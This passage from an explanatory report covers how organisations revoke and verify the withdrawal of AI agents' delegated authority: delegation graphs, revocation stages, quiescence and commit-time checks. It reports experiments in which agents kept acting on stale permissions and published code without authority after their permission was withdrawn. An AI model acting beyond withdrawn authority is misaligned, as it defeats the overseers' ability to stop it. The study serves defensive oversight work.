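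Withdrawing a delegation can end one of an agent's permissions and leave others intact, so the graph has to be drawn separately for each permission. Liu and colleagues attach a resource, an action and any constraints to every delegation. If only the purchasing agent (A) gave the stock-checker (C) access to supplier prices, the graph for prices has a single path to C. Withdrawing the delegation from A to C then ends C's access to prices, while shelf counts continue.

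#### The agent the revoker cannot see

Suppose the only path runs from the root to A to C to D, and D belongs to the supplier. Withdrawing A to C should stop both C and D. But the firm's administrators see only their own agents, so they revoke C and miss D, which keeps working on authority that has been withdrawn. Liu and colleagues call this under-revocation and trace it to the way organisations already run their systems. An OAuth server, for example, revokes the tokens it issued itself. The people who withdrew the authority may never find out about under-revocation, whereas somebody will probably notice in the morning if over-revocation has interrupted legitimate work.

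#### Two withdrawals at once

In the last row of the table, withdrawing both A to C and B to C leaves C and D without a path, although withdrawing either one alone cuts off no agent. A system that checks each withdrawal against the original graph and combines the results will wrongly conclude that no agent loses authority. It can avoid this mistake by updating the graph after the first withdrawal or treating both withdrawals as one change.

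Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs. In about 21% of the sets, combining the lists of agents that lose authority under each withdrawal alone missed at least one agent that loses authority when all the withdrawals happen together. The graphs were artificial, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often this would happen in real firms, but the error could matter in practice because administrators responding to a break-in are likely to withdraw many delegations at once.

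### Proving the result to an outside service

The supplier does not hold the firm's delegation graph, so it would otherwise have to trust the firm about which agents have lost authority. Under VERA, the firm sends a proof with two lists, one of the agents that lose authority and one of those that keep it. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof includes an intact path of signed delegations.

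A dishonest or faulty issuer could still make C look cut off by hiding the delegation from B to C. To prevent this, C's organisation signs a list of every delegation C has accepted, and the supplier compares it with the issuer's list. A signed roster of all the agents that had authority before the revocation ensures that none is missing from both lists. Checking a proof took 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000. The supplier does this check once per revocation, so ordinary calls are no slower.

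The proof also reveals a lot, and a firm may not want its suppliers to know which of its departments share which agents. In the tests, the proof was about two-thirds the size of the full signed graph. VERA does not send revocation notices, so the firm still needs a status list, an event stream or one of the other methods, each of which has some delay.

### Do real agents share parents and cross organisations?

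It is harder to determine which agents lose authority when an agent has more than one parent or when organisations share an agent. Liu and colleagues built 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for systems of several agents, and ran each one 20 times. They extracted 2,000 delegations from the 500 traces. An agent had more than one parent in 13 of the 25 combinations, and organisations shared an agent in 8.

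They then withdrew 1,960 delegations, one at a time. Stopping every agent in the subtree was correct in 35.7% of cases, and stopping only the agents visible to the revoking organisation was correct in 49%. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another parent, VERA always kept the agent running and the subtree method always stopped it. That result follows from the definitions, and the 320 cases include only 16 different ones because the 20 runs of each combination were identical.

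The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the study shows that these patterns arise in working agent software, but not how common they are. They also examined 28 LangGraph applications written by other people and found that 31 of the 47 graphs they extracted had a step with more than one parent. But those graphs show the order in which a program's steps can run, and a step that follows two others has not necessarily received authority from both.

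### When a surviving path is not enough

VERA assumes that any one surviving path is sufficient. Liu and colleagues state this limit openly, and it fails in several ordinary situations.

#### Joint approval

Suppose large orders need approval from both the purchasing manager and the finance department. If finance withdraws, the purchasing agent should stop placing large orders, although a path still leads to it from the manager. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, handle this by recording which sets of roots are sufficient. For large orders the record might be

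{purchasing manager, finance} or {plant director}

If finance withdraws, the first set fails, and the agent can continue only if the plant director has also approved. If every set has one member, any remaining root is enough for the agent to continue, as in VERA.

#### Work that changes sponsors

The stock-checker may be halfway through a count for the purchasing agent when the firm withdraws that delegation, but it still has valid authority from the maintenance department. If it finishes the count, it uses that authority for a purpose maintenance never approved. Zhu and Wang describe this as laundering authority through a shared worker. They propose an explicit switch, in which the system rechecks that piece of work under the remaining authority and either records the change of sponsor or stops the work while the agent keeps running. Work already in a queue needs further treatment because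 it may no longer depend on the agent.

#### Compromised agents

If attackers control the purchasing agent (A), withdrawing its delegation to the stock-checker (C) is not enough. A might also have delegated to another agent, E, which delegated to C, so a second path from A to C would remain. The firm should withdraw the root's delegation to A, which breaks every path through A. Even then, C keeps its authority from maintenance and might already have taken in harmful instructions from A, which wouldn't be recorded in the delegation graph. If the firm suspects C, it has to remove or suspend the whole agent and accept the interruption to maintenance.

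#### Grants that only matter later

A system that stores only agents' current permissions cannot determine what a revocation should change. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an organisation authorises one agent to export data, and that agent passes the permission to a second agent, which schedules an export. In another version, the organisation has also authorised the second agent directly. Both versions have the same current permissions and the same list of who can reach whom through delegations. When the organisation withdraws the first agent's grant, the export must stop in the first version, but it may proceed in the second because the second agent still has its direct authorisation.

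Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. In a chain of a root and ten agents, each delegating to the next, there are 45 possible shortcuts that skip one or more agents. Adding any combination of them doesn't change who can reach whom, but each shortcut could keep an agent authorised if an ordinary link is later withdrawn. The chain therefore has 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible histories that are indistinguishable by current reachability but can require different decisions after a withdrawal.

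A database can easily store 45 yes-or-no facts, but a language model working from a summary does much worse. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models short extracts from the record of grants and revocations, in 16 pairs of cases with opposite correct answers. The models got both answers right in at most two pairs. When they were also given the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. A deployer should therefore keep the record of grants in an ordinary database and enforce permissions from it, rather than rely on an agent to remember who authorised it.

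### What database designers had already worked out

Database designers have also had to decide what happens when a user holds the same privilege from two sources and one withdraws it. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes an IBM system in which users could share tables and let others share them further. Revoking a grant should leave the database as if that grant had never been made. The system therefore withdrew the user's privilege and every later grant that depended on it, but kept any privilege or grant that an independent source still supported.

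Under this rule, the order of events matters. Suppose Bea lets Tom delete rows at time 20, Tom passes the permission to Ulla at time 25, and Carl gives Tom the same permission at time 30. Bea revokes her grant at time 35. Tom keeps the permission because of Carl's grant. Ulla loses it, because without Bea's grant Tom would have had nothing to pass on at time 25. VERA's formula doesn't include times, so it would let Ulla keep the permission through Carl's grant to Tom. Either rule is defensible, but organisations that apply different ones will disagree about who is still authorised.

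The stored record also has to be complete. The original mechanism kept at most one grant of each kind between any two users, so it could deny access to someone who should have had it. Storing every grant separately fixed this.

Griffiths and Wade also noticed the laundering problem. If a manager gives an assistant a privilege specifically to pass to a contractor, the manager expects that revoking it will stop the contractor. But an unrelated grant to the assistant from someone else could let the contractor continue, and the manager would have no way to know. Griffiths and Wade proposed optional labels that tie an onward grant to its source, so that revoking the source's grant removes the onward one regardless of what else the assistant holds.

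#### When cascading does harm

Revoking everything downstream can be the wrong policy even when the system correctly identifies which grants are downstream. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, consider someone who changes jobs. If a purchasing manager is promoted and the firm withdraws her old privileges, a cascading revocation would delete every delegation she had set up, and her successor would have to issue them all again. To avoid this, they added a type of revocation that leaves onward grants in place.

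They also added negative authorisations, which block a privilege without deleting it. Lifting the block restores everything as it was. This would suit an alarm that might be false. The firm could suspend the purchasing agent at 02:00 and, if the manager found nothing wrong in the morning, lift the block without having to rebuild the agent's delegations.

In 2001 Hagström and colleagues organised these choices along three dimensions. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, set them out as follows:

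| Dimension | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the named party loses authority | Global: parties it authorised are affected too |
| Dominance | Weak: grants from other parties stand | Strong: the revoker also overrides grantors that depend on it |
| Resilience | Delete: a new grant can restore access | Negative: a standing ban overrides new grants until someone lifts it |

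A revocation can be weak or strong, local or global, and either a deletion or negative, which makes eight possible schemes. Revocation in VERA amounts to a weak, global deletion. A local revocation is appropriate when a manager is promoted, while a hijacked agent requires one that is strong, global and negative.

*Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014) defines a party's rights as independent of the revoker if some active chain leads from the source of authority to that party without passing through the revoker. VERA checks only whether a chain avoids the withdrawn delegation, so the second route from A through E to C survives under VERA but would not survive a strong revocation by A.

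Cramer and Casini found flaws in the 2001 scheme. One, which matters especially for fast software, is that the order of actions can change the result of a revocation. Suppose A has authorised both B and C, and is about to make a strong, global deletion of B's rights just as B is about to authorise C as well. C keeps the access A gave it if A acts first, but loses it if B acts first. Agents can issue delegations within milliseconds of one another, so an administrator using such a scheme could not predict the result of a revocation. Cramer and Casini also reject weak negative revocation as contradictory, because a weak revocation leaves other parties' grants in place, while a negative one imposes a standing ban that overrides them.

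### Tokens that agents narrow and pass on offline

All these methods require a record of the delegations, but for some tokens nobody has one. The holder of a Macaroon or Biscuit token, for example, can make a more restricted copy and give it to another agent without contacting the issuer.

A macaroon does this with a chain of keyed fingerprints. The issuer has a secret key *k* and gives the token an identifier. The fingerprints are

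*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)
*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "read stock levels only")
*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "warehouse 3 only")

where HMAC is a function that nobody can run backwards. The token contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest fingerprint. The purchasing agent, holding *t*₁, can add the warehouse restriction and pass *t*₂ to the stock-checker. The stock-checker can add further restrictions but cannot remove one, because it would need an earlier fingerprint. A service that knows *k* recomputes the chain and checks that the last value matches. Biscuits achieve a similar result with public-key signatures, so a service can check them without knowing a secret.

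Narrowing limits a sub-agent's permissions from the start. Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptographic narrowing prevents later delegations from expanding those permissions, although choosing the right initial permissions may still depend on a model's judgement.

Such a token is harder to revoke. South calls the problem largely unsolved because, when a user revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to apply that decision to tokens that agents have already passed down the chain. The issuer may not know how many copies exist or who has them. Each copy of a macaroon contains the original identifier, so a service that receives notice of the revocation can refuse them all. But the service still needs some way to receive that notice, and the offline design was meant to let it accept tokens without an outside check.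 Refusing the identifier also cuts off every agent whose token derives from the original. The stock-checker would keep its access only if it held a separate token from maintenance and presented that one.

South's alternative for centrally managed systems is OAuth token exchange, in which an agent requests each narrower token from the authorization server. This creates the missing record and simplifies revocation, but every delegation requires a request to the server.

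### Across organisations

When the chain leaves the firm, even a central server has information about only part of it, because no single organisation observes the whole chain (Reece, 2026). The supplier still has to choose between asking the firm at every call and relying on stored information that may be out of date. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a statement of requirements submitted to the IETF in August, Reece calls reconciling offline checks with timely revocation a central tension and does not claim to resolve it. Reece proposes requiring that a service be able to verify a revocation offline, determine how old its information is, and refuse requests once that information exceeds a set age.

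VERA meets part of this requirement, because the supplier can check a revocation without calling the firm. But the organisations must exchange keys in advance and agree on a shared roster of agents. A manufacturer and its regular suppliers could arrange that. Reece is concerned with the open case, in which agents from many organisations deal with each other without any agreement specific to the interaction. A shared roster is hard to imagine in that case.

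### The cascade proposed for OAuth

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), an April draft from China Mobile, proposes a more direct solution for OAuth. The existing revocation standard acts on one token at a time, so a sub-agent's tokens stay valid after its parent loses access. The draft would add an endpoint that accepts an agent's identifier, a reason and a cascade depth. A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, and −1 also revokes every agent below it. The caller can also suspend an agent for a set number of seconds or remove only some of its permissions. The reply lists each agent affected, the number of tokens revoked and any failures.

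However, the request identifies an agent and has no field for a single delegation. If the firm revokes the purchasing agent at depth 0, the stock-checker's purchasing tokens remain valid. At depth −1, the cascade reaches the stock-checker, but Chen and Su give no rule for an agent with a second parent. A server that followed the draft's default of revoking all of an agent's tokens would also revoke those the stock-checker uses for maintenance. The server can also report the operation as completed while the supplier's agents, which it has no record of, are still working.

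Developers should treat the draft as preliminary. It was an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, its security considerations section reads "TBD", and the first version reached its expiry date on 29 October 2026.

### Copied, replaced and restored agents

A deployer can also change the graph by copying an agent, without delegating anything. Suppose the purchasing agent has a limit of $5,000 and has spent $1,200 when the firm starts a second copy to handle a busy night. If each copy inherits the original limit, the two can spend $10,000 between them without either exceeding its own limit.

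Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, treat each copy or new version as a separate party that must receive a share of the original's remaining authority. The firm could give one copy $2,000 and the other $1,800, and the original would lose its authority the moment the copies gained theirs. Otherwise, a crash halfway through the change could leave both the old and new versions able to buy.

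Revoking an ancestor then cuts off every later version whose authority depends on it, including a copy that was offline at the time and comes back online the next day. That copy needs a new grant from an independent source to continue. Restoring an old version is the easiest case to get wrong, because the restored files are identical to those of an agent that once had permission. Under the scheme by Zhu and Wang, the restored agent gets a new identity and a new authorisation decision, and it does not recover money already spent or grants the firm has revoked. Their prototype made the right decision in all 32 cases defined beforehand. As with a gateway, the guarantee covers only purchases that pass through the program that checks these records.

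## When a revocation can be called complete

Suppose the alarm at 02:00 withdrew exactly the right delegation, and the purchasing manager wakes to find the word "revoked" on the firm's dashboard. She wants to know whether the agent could still buy anything after 02:00, and whether anything it started before then can still go through. She can't tell from that word alone, because different systems display it at different stages of revocation.

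### Six stages of a revocation

A firm may run several gateways, each with its own copy of the current permissions. A receiver takes in revocation notices and passes them to the gateways it serves. For this arrangement, *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu, Yu and Zhang, distinguishes six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a signed notice |
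| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the notice and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway on a stated list has begun refusing the credential and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through those gateways during a stated period |

A revocation is complete when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C1 to C3 only track the progress of a message, and a gateway that received notice of the revocation by another route would also satisfy C4.

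Many success messages appear in the early stages of revocation. A dashboard connected to the authorization server can show "revoked" at C0, before any notice has gone out. When a supplier's system acknowledges a pushed security event, the revocation has reached C2. Liu, Yu and Zhang point out that even the completion notice in *Global Token Revocation* covers only the server's own tokens and logins and requires no receipt from any gateway.

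### Why a stored notice is not enough

Suppose that on two nights the issuer records a revocation, sends the notice, and gets an acknowledgement from a receiver that stores it safely. On Monday the receiver passes the notice to all its gateways, and they refuse the agent's calls. On Tuesday the link to one gateway is down, so that gateway keeps applying the old permissions and one of the agent's calls takes effect.

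The records up to C3 are identical on both nights, so any rule that uses only those records must give the same verdict for both, even if the same stages are logged better. A verdict of "complete" is wrong on Tuesday, and a verdict of "not complete" means the rule can never confirm a revocation that worked.

To call a revocation complete, the firm needs evidence from the gateways and the systems they protect, or a guarantee about what a gateway does when it has missed a notice. Liu, Yu and Zhang allow for such guarantees, including a strict limit on delivery time or gateways that refuse calls when they cannot confirm a permission. Expiry is the simplest guarantee. If every gateway checks expiry times against an accurate clock, the manager can conclude without receipts that the purchasing agent's token stopped working by 02:40. Receipts are useful if someone needs to confirm the revocation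 before then.

### An experiment with one receiver cut off

Liu, Yu and Zhang reproduced the Tuesday failure on 16 cloud machines. Eight ran gateways, and two ran receivers that each served four gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, the services that the calls acted on, and the test equipment. In each phase, a program made 225 calls with a revoked delegation. Any call that got through created a file or a database row, and the researchers counted those instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

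Each block of the experiment had three phases. In normal operation, both receivers passed on the notice, and the gateways refused all 225 calls. In the fault phase, a firewall rule blocked only the second receiver's traffic to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect. Once the researchers removed the rule, the gateways received the notice and again refused every call.

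All 30 blocks gave these numbers, as did 30 more on a second set of 16 machines. The researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the gateways they were going to cut off, which fixed the share at 49.78% in advance. That figure is therefore not an estimate of how often real gateways miss a notice, and the 60 identical blocks are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. The experiment does show that a firm can hold a valid acknowledgement and a stored notice from every receiver while half its gateways still use old permissions.

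#### With a live agent

Those calls came from a fixed list. In another test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose its own calls while working on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access just after its first tool call. They ran each task twice with the revocation notice delivered normally and twice with it stuck at the receivers.

| | Normal delivery | Notice stored but not enforced |
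|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls once the gateways began refusing it, so the two columns do not reflect the same behaviour. The agent was also poor at the tasks. Only 4 of the test's 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, passed the benchmark's own check. The 145 changes show that an agent left with stale permissions will go on using them, but not how much useful or harmful work it would finish.

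#### What a firm would have to collect

Liu, Yu and Zhang also built a monitor that gathers receipts and observed effects and returns one of four verdicts: complete within its stated bounds, partly enforced, undetermined or violated. If a forbidden effect occurs, the verdict stays "violated" even if the missing receipt arrives later. They tested the monitor on eight cases they wrote themselves, only one of which was a completed revocation, and it judged all eight correctly. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared the other seven complete. A rule that stopped at C4 was wrong about five, because a gateway can return its receipt after a call has gone through or before anyone has checked for effects.

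The monitor's result covers only the gateways, calls and period that the firm listed beforehand, so a gateway missing from the list could still be accepting the credential. Periods without calls are also hard to interpret. In three of the runs with normal delivery, the agent made no further calls, so the monitor had no calls to check. In such cases, a firm could send a harmless test call through each gateway with the revoked credential.

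Until the receipts arrive, the firm can pause high-impact work or check each call with the issuer. A second delivery route is of limited help, because once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, the sender no longer treats it as pending, and a receiver that later polls for missed notices gets nothing. The system therefore needs a way to start a repair when gateway receipts are missing. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with a fifth of them cut off, pushing notices and repairing gaps independently let through fewer than one stale call per gateway, compared with about 51 when gateways polled a log. With half of them cut off, the repairs exceeded the message budget set in advance.

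### Work already under way

Perfect enforcement from 02:00 would not have stopped the purchasing agent's order. The agent had sent it at 01:55, and it was waiting in the supplier's queue when the alarm went off. The supplier accepted it at 02:10 without any further call from the agent, so the firm's gateways had nothing to refuse. Such an order is work in flight, meaning work that an agent started under an authority and had not finished when the firm withdrew that authority.

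A careful operator might look for more than a revoked token. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which the operator sees three reassuring signs and the work still goes through. Applied to the late order, the signs mean the following:

| Sign | What it establishes | Why the order can still go through |
|---|---|---|
| The task's status is "cancelled" | The service received a request to cancel | The work behind the task may continue |
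| The agent's process has ended | One program has stopped on one machine | The order is on the supplier's machine |
| The token is revoked | The issuer no longer honours it | The supplier may not check the token again |

Combining them doesn't help, because the queued order no longer depends on the task, the process or the token. The order could also have created further work, such as a warehouse reservation or a credential for a delivery company's agent.

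#### Cancellation as a request

A cancelled task is the sign of a complete revocation most likely to mislead. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) handles long-running work through an extension called Tasks. The server gives the client a task number, and the client checks back for the result. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, lets a client ask to cancel at any time. The server must acknowledge the request but need not stop the work. The task may still show "working", and it may end as "completed" if the work finishes first. The client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the request, which would leave an operator with no easy way to find out how the task ended.

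Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to one another, takes the same approach. A server attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed" (quoted in *Airlock*, 2026). Agno, a framework that supports A2A, warns in its *Cancel Agent Task* documentation that a "canceled" status does not prove that an active worker has stopped.

The protocols could hardly guarantee more, since a remote service may already have shipped the goods when the request arrives. Within one system, cancellation can work well if the worker checks for it. *Nexus* (2026) reports a test in which workers wrote one record at each of twelve stages and received a cancellation after the third. Those that checked before each stage wrote nothing more. The check can't interrupt a stage already running or a request already sent to a model. In 2026 tests, the stop and cancel controls in agent frameworks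 did not reliably halt every effect, a problem that *Stop Means Stop* (2026) set out to measure and repair.

### Closing one source of authority

Zhu and Wang propose a stronger condition, root-scoped quiescence, which applies to one root of the delegation graph at a time. The firm reaches quiescence for the purchasing manager's mandate when no action under that mandate can still take effect at any listed service and the firm has accounted for any actions that got through at the end. The stock-checker can keep working for maintenance, provided the firm has explicitly moved that work to maintenance's authority.

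#### The procedure

1. **The cut.** The firm's ledger marks the mandate's current generation as ended. From that moment, no one can issue, pass on or enlarge authority under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services to hear from and the list of messages still travelling between them.
2. **A barrier at each service.** When a service learns of the cut, it writes a barrier into its own log. It refuses anything that comes up for acceptance under the old authority after the barrier, and it issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted before.
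3. **An outcome for every item.** Each task, timer, queued message, reservation and derived credential must have ended, lost its ability to cause effects, received a receipt for an earlier acceptance, or moved to another valid authority.
4. **An outcome for every message between services.** Each message has its own number and must end in exactly one way: a service accepted it into work on the list, refused it, or let it expire.

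The cut alone would not stop the late order, because it takes effect only in the firm's ledger. The supplier refuses the order only if it has already written its barrier. A barrier written at 02:05 stops the order at 02:10, but if the supplier doesn't write it until 02:15, the order stands and the firm receives a receipt for it. The supplier's log records both the barrier and the order, so nobody has to compare the supplier's clock with the firm's.

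This assumes that the supplier makes its last decision about the order at 02:10. If it approves orders when they enter the queue and never checks them again, the order passed the last check at 01:55, and a barrier at 02:05 comes too late. A firm that wants to rely on barriers has to ask each supplier at what point it last checks an order.

Messages must be tracked separately because two services can each correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. Comparing the number of messages sent and received isn't enough, because the totals would still match if one message was lost and another arrived twice. Computer scientists met this problem decades ago when trying to detect whether a computation spread across many machines had finished. Zhu and Wang borrow their treatment of messages in transit but ask a different question, because a busy machine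 may be doing legitimate work for another department, and one that appears idle may hold a purchase scheduled for Friday.

#### Three verdicts

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and nothing remains open. "Not quiescent" means that somebody has found a live item, such as an unanswered message, even if other evidence is missing. "Indeterminate" means that no live item is known but evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting, however long, does not change a verdict of "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

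Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never falsely certifies quiescence, provided that the list of services is complete, every protected action passes through a barrier, and each service reports honestly.

They tested a working version on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker had already scheduled an action when the controller intervened:

| Intervention | Cases | What happened to the late action |
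|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | Accepted both times |
| A cut without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| A cut and a barrier | 2 | Refused both times |
| A cut and a barrier, followed by a restart or an attempt from a process with old information | 2 | Refused both times |

In other cases, the test left out a barrier or included a service that provided no evidence, and the system correctly returned "indeterminate". All 17 cases produced the registered result. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

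These tests show that the program follows its design and that the barrier, not the cancellation, stops the late action. They show little about real suppliers, because everything ran locally without any outside service and the actions were harmless log entries.

#### Services that give no evidence

Some suppliers will offer no barrier, no final receipt and no reliable way to ask about unfinished work. For them the verdict remains "indeterminate", and better software at the firm cannot change it, because two suppliers could send the firm identical replies while only one of them still held a live order. If even one supplier is like this, the firm cannot have a certificate covering the whole mandate.

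A firm can prepare for this by giving its agents less authority with such suppliers, or by agreeing with the suppliers that unconfirmed orders lapse after an hour. If it does neither, someone has to phone the supplier in the morning.

### Checking authority at the moment of effect

A barrier works because the service checks authority when it makes the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) generalizes this into a rule called commit-time authorization. An agent typically reads an approval, prepares a request and submits it later. Under the rule, the service must find a complete and current justification for that exact change in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent.

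For the late order, the supplier would need to establish that:

- an approval for this order is still in force;
- the facts behind it, such as the price list, have not changed;
- any step that had to come first, such as the stock count, has finished;
- the supplier, part and quantity match what the approval covers; and
- no one has cancelled the task from which the order came.

The same justification must meet all of these conditions. Suppose the manager approves 100 pumps at $40 each, and the price then rises to $55. Her deputy approves the new price but withdraws that approval a minute later. A service that checks each condition separately would find an approval in force (the manager's) and an approval that matches the current price (the deputy's). But no approval still in force covers 100 pumps at $55, so the order should fail.

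The check and the change must be one indivisible step because an approval can disappear between them. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models, keeping approvals and the records that the agent changed in separate services. Checking both services just before the change caught approvals that had already disappeared, but when the approval disappeared after that check, the unauthorised change went through in all 15 runs. Santos-Grueiro's scheme for separate services requires the approval service to issue a permit before the change, and the service denied the permit in all 15 runs.

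#### Success without authority

In another test, coding agents fixed software bugs and published the results. While they worked, they lost permission to publish to the live system without being told. Three of the models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) were run 12 times with a service that checked only whether the files had changed, and the agents published without authority every time. In a further 12 runs, the service also checked permission, and no agent published without authority. In 11 of these, the agents followed their instructions and published to a separate trial system for which they still had approval. In the other run, the agent stopped.

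The unauthorised fixes passed their software tests, so a firm that measured only results would have counted them as successes. In customer-service tasks from an established benchmark, the official scoring also gave full marks for changes made after the customer's permission had ended.

Telling the agent about the revocation helps. In another set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 without authority when it received no notice and 1 of 36 when it did. For Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, the number fell from 34 to 10. But a revocation can arrive after the agent last looked, so the service still has to check for revocation.

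Similar failures have occurred in products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories, for flaws since fixed, in which an agent product did something its approval did not cover. In five of them, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, so they can't be used to estimate a general failure rate.

#### Reservations that outlive the approval

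The indivisible check is straightforward when one service holds both the approval and the data, but in the overnight purchase the firm holds the approval and the supplier holds the order book. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact change, and the service that holds the data uses up the permit as it makes the change.

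This reopens a small exposure window, since a reservation keeps working until it expires even if the firm revokes the approval behind it. If τ is the reservation's lifetime and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the change can happen at most

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the reservation. A ten-second reservation issued at 01:59:55 could therefore complete an order at 02:00:05, or slightly later if the clocks disagree. A deployer can shorten the lifetime, but then some legitimate work fails. With 16 client programs running at once across two machines, about 97% of changes to separate records finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime, and all of them did within 300 milliseconds.

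Selecting a complete justification delays ordinary work only slightly, adding less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The added time is measured against a simpler authorization check, so it excludes the time needed to contact an approval service.

The supplier also has to take part. The guarantee does not apply if the supplier's order system accepts purchases through another route that skips the check, or if the firm forgets to list a fact the approval depends on. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only with simulated clock ticks.

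### Effects that have already happened

Once the supplier has accepted the order, the firm cannot undo it through revocation, which only ends the agent's power to cause new effects. Reversing an earlier effect requires a new action, such as cancelling the order or returning the parts. Computer scientists call this compensation. Whether the firm must pay for the parts in the meantime depends partly on who authorised the order.

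Zhu and Wang separate compensation from revocation because compensation needs its own authority. If the firm has withdrawn all of the purchasing agent's permissions, the agent cannot cancel the order it placed. Restoring its access would give that job to the software that set off the alarm. It is safer if, before anything goes wrong, the firm gives the power to cancel orders to a person or to a separate program with no other permissions.

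Before compensating, the firm must find out what happened. If the connection failed while the agent was submitting an order, the firm may not know whether the supplier received it. Treating the order as cancelled could leave the firm with parts it did not expect, and submitting it again could double the purchase. Zhu and Wang cite AID-Guard, a system that keeps such a request open until the provider reports a final result or confirms both that nothing happened and that the request can no longer arrive.

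Compensation also varies in how much it can restore. A supplier may cancel an order for a fee, and an administrator can recover a deleted file if a backup exists. But if the agent has emailed confidential prices to a competitor, the competitor will still know them after the firm apologizes and asks for the message to be deleted. Commit-time checks and human approvals are most valuable for actions like this, which the firm has no good way to remedy afterwards.

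### Evidence for retiring an agent

To shut an agent down for good, a firm needs quiescence for every root under which the agent has worked. The stock-checker, for example, may have finished everything for purchasing but still have a count under way for maintenance. South's de-provisioning steps deal with the agent's registration, access and property, but they don't establish what happened to its unfinished work.

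Zhu and Wang describe a framework called Bounded Agent Closure, which sorts the evidence for a shutdown under four headings: authority, execution, commitment and operational state. For the purchasing agent, a firm might collect the following:

| Heading | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Authority | Receipts from every gateway and service that accepted the agent's credentials or any it passed on |
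| Execution | Confirmation that its processes, scheduled jobs and tasks with sub-agents have ended |
| Commitment | A final outcome for each order and reservation, and the name of whoever now handles any that remain open |
| Operational state | A record of who has taken over its data, logs and accounts |

If the firm deletes the agent's registration first, its staff may struggle to match a supplier's receipt to the agent that placed the order. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can prevent this kind of mistake with a marker called a finalizer, which delays the deletion of a resource until the program responsible for cleaning up removes the marker. A firm could keep an agent's record open in the same way, but Zhu and Wang note that removing a finalizer does not by itself account for effects outside the system. The firm would still need evidence from the supplier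 about any order in the supplier's queue.

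## Who may revoke, and who must act when nobody is watching

The purchasing agent lost its credential at 02:00 because somebody had connected a spending alarm to the authorization server months earlier. The supplier could also have stopped the agent by refusing its calls, and the vendor could have shut down the program. But nobody had asked either to watch for overspending, and a supplier has little reason to turn away a paying customer.

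### Power, right and duty

A party has the power to revoke if it can make the agent's credential or delegation stop working. It has the right to revoke if a contract, the law or the firm's own rules allow it, and the duty if somebody can hold it accountable for not revoking.

The power, the right and the duty to revoke an agent's credential often don't belong to the same person. An engineer who has changed teams but still knows the administrator password has the power to revoke the purchasing agent's credential, but not the right. The purchasing manager has the right to withdraw her own mandate at any hour, but she lacks the power if only the IT department can use the revocation console. A night operator may have a duty to stop runaway agents but an account that only lets him view them. A firm can find such gaps before an incident by checking who has all three for every agent at every hour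 of the week.

### Who holds the power

| Holder | What it can see | What it can cut off | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The mandate and, later, the results | The authority it gave | Colleagues who depend on the agent's work |
| Deployer | Its own logs and permission records | The agent's access through the deployer's systems | Departments that share the agent |
| Agent vendor | How the product behaves across customers | The product, for one customer or all | Every customer who relies on it |
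| Model developer | Requests to the model, if it hosts the model | Access to the hosted model | Every product that uses the same account |
| Token issuer | Which tokens it issued and renewed | Renewals, and tokens that services check with it | Everyone whose access depends on that issuer |
| Relying service | Calls to its own systems | Access to itself | Customers whose agents are sound |
| Payment network | Amounts, times and payees | Payments | A seller who has already shipped |
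| Regulator or court | What the parties report or must disclose | Usually nothing directly, but it can order others to act | Anyone the order covers |

Those who can stop the most agents tend to know the least about any particular one. A model developer might be able to halt thousands of agents at once, but it can't tell whether buying $4,000 of pumps falls within the mandate of the purchasing manager, who would know at a glance but is asleep.

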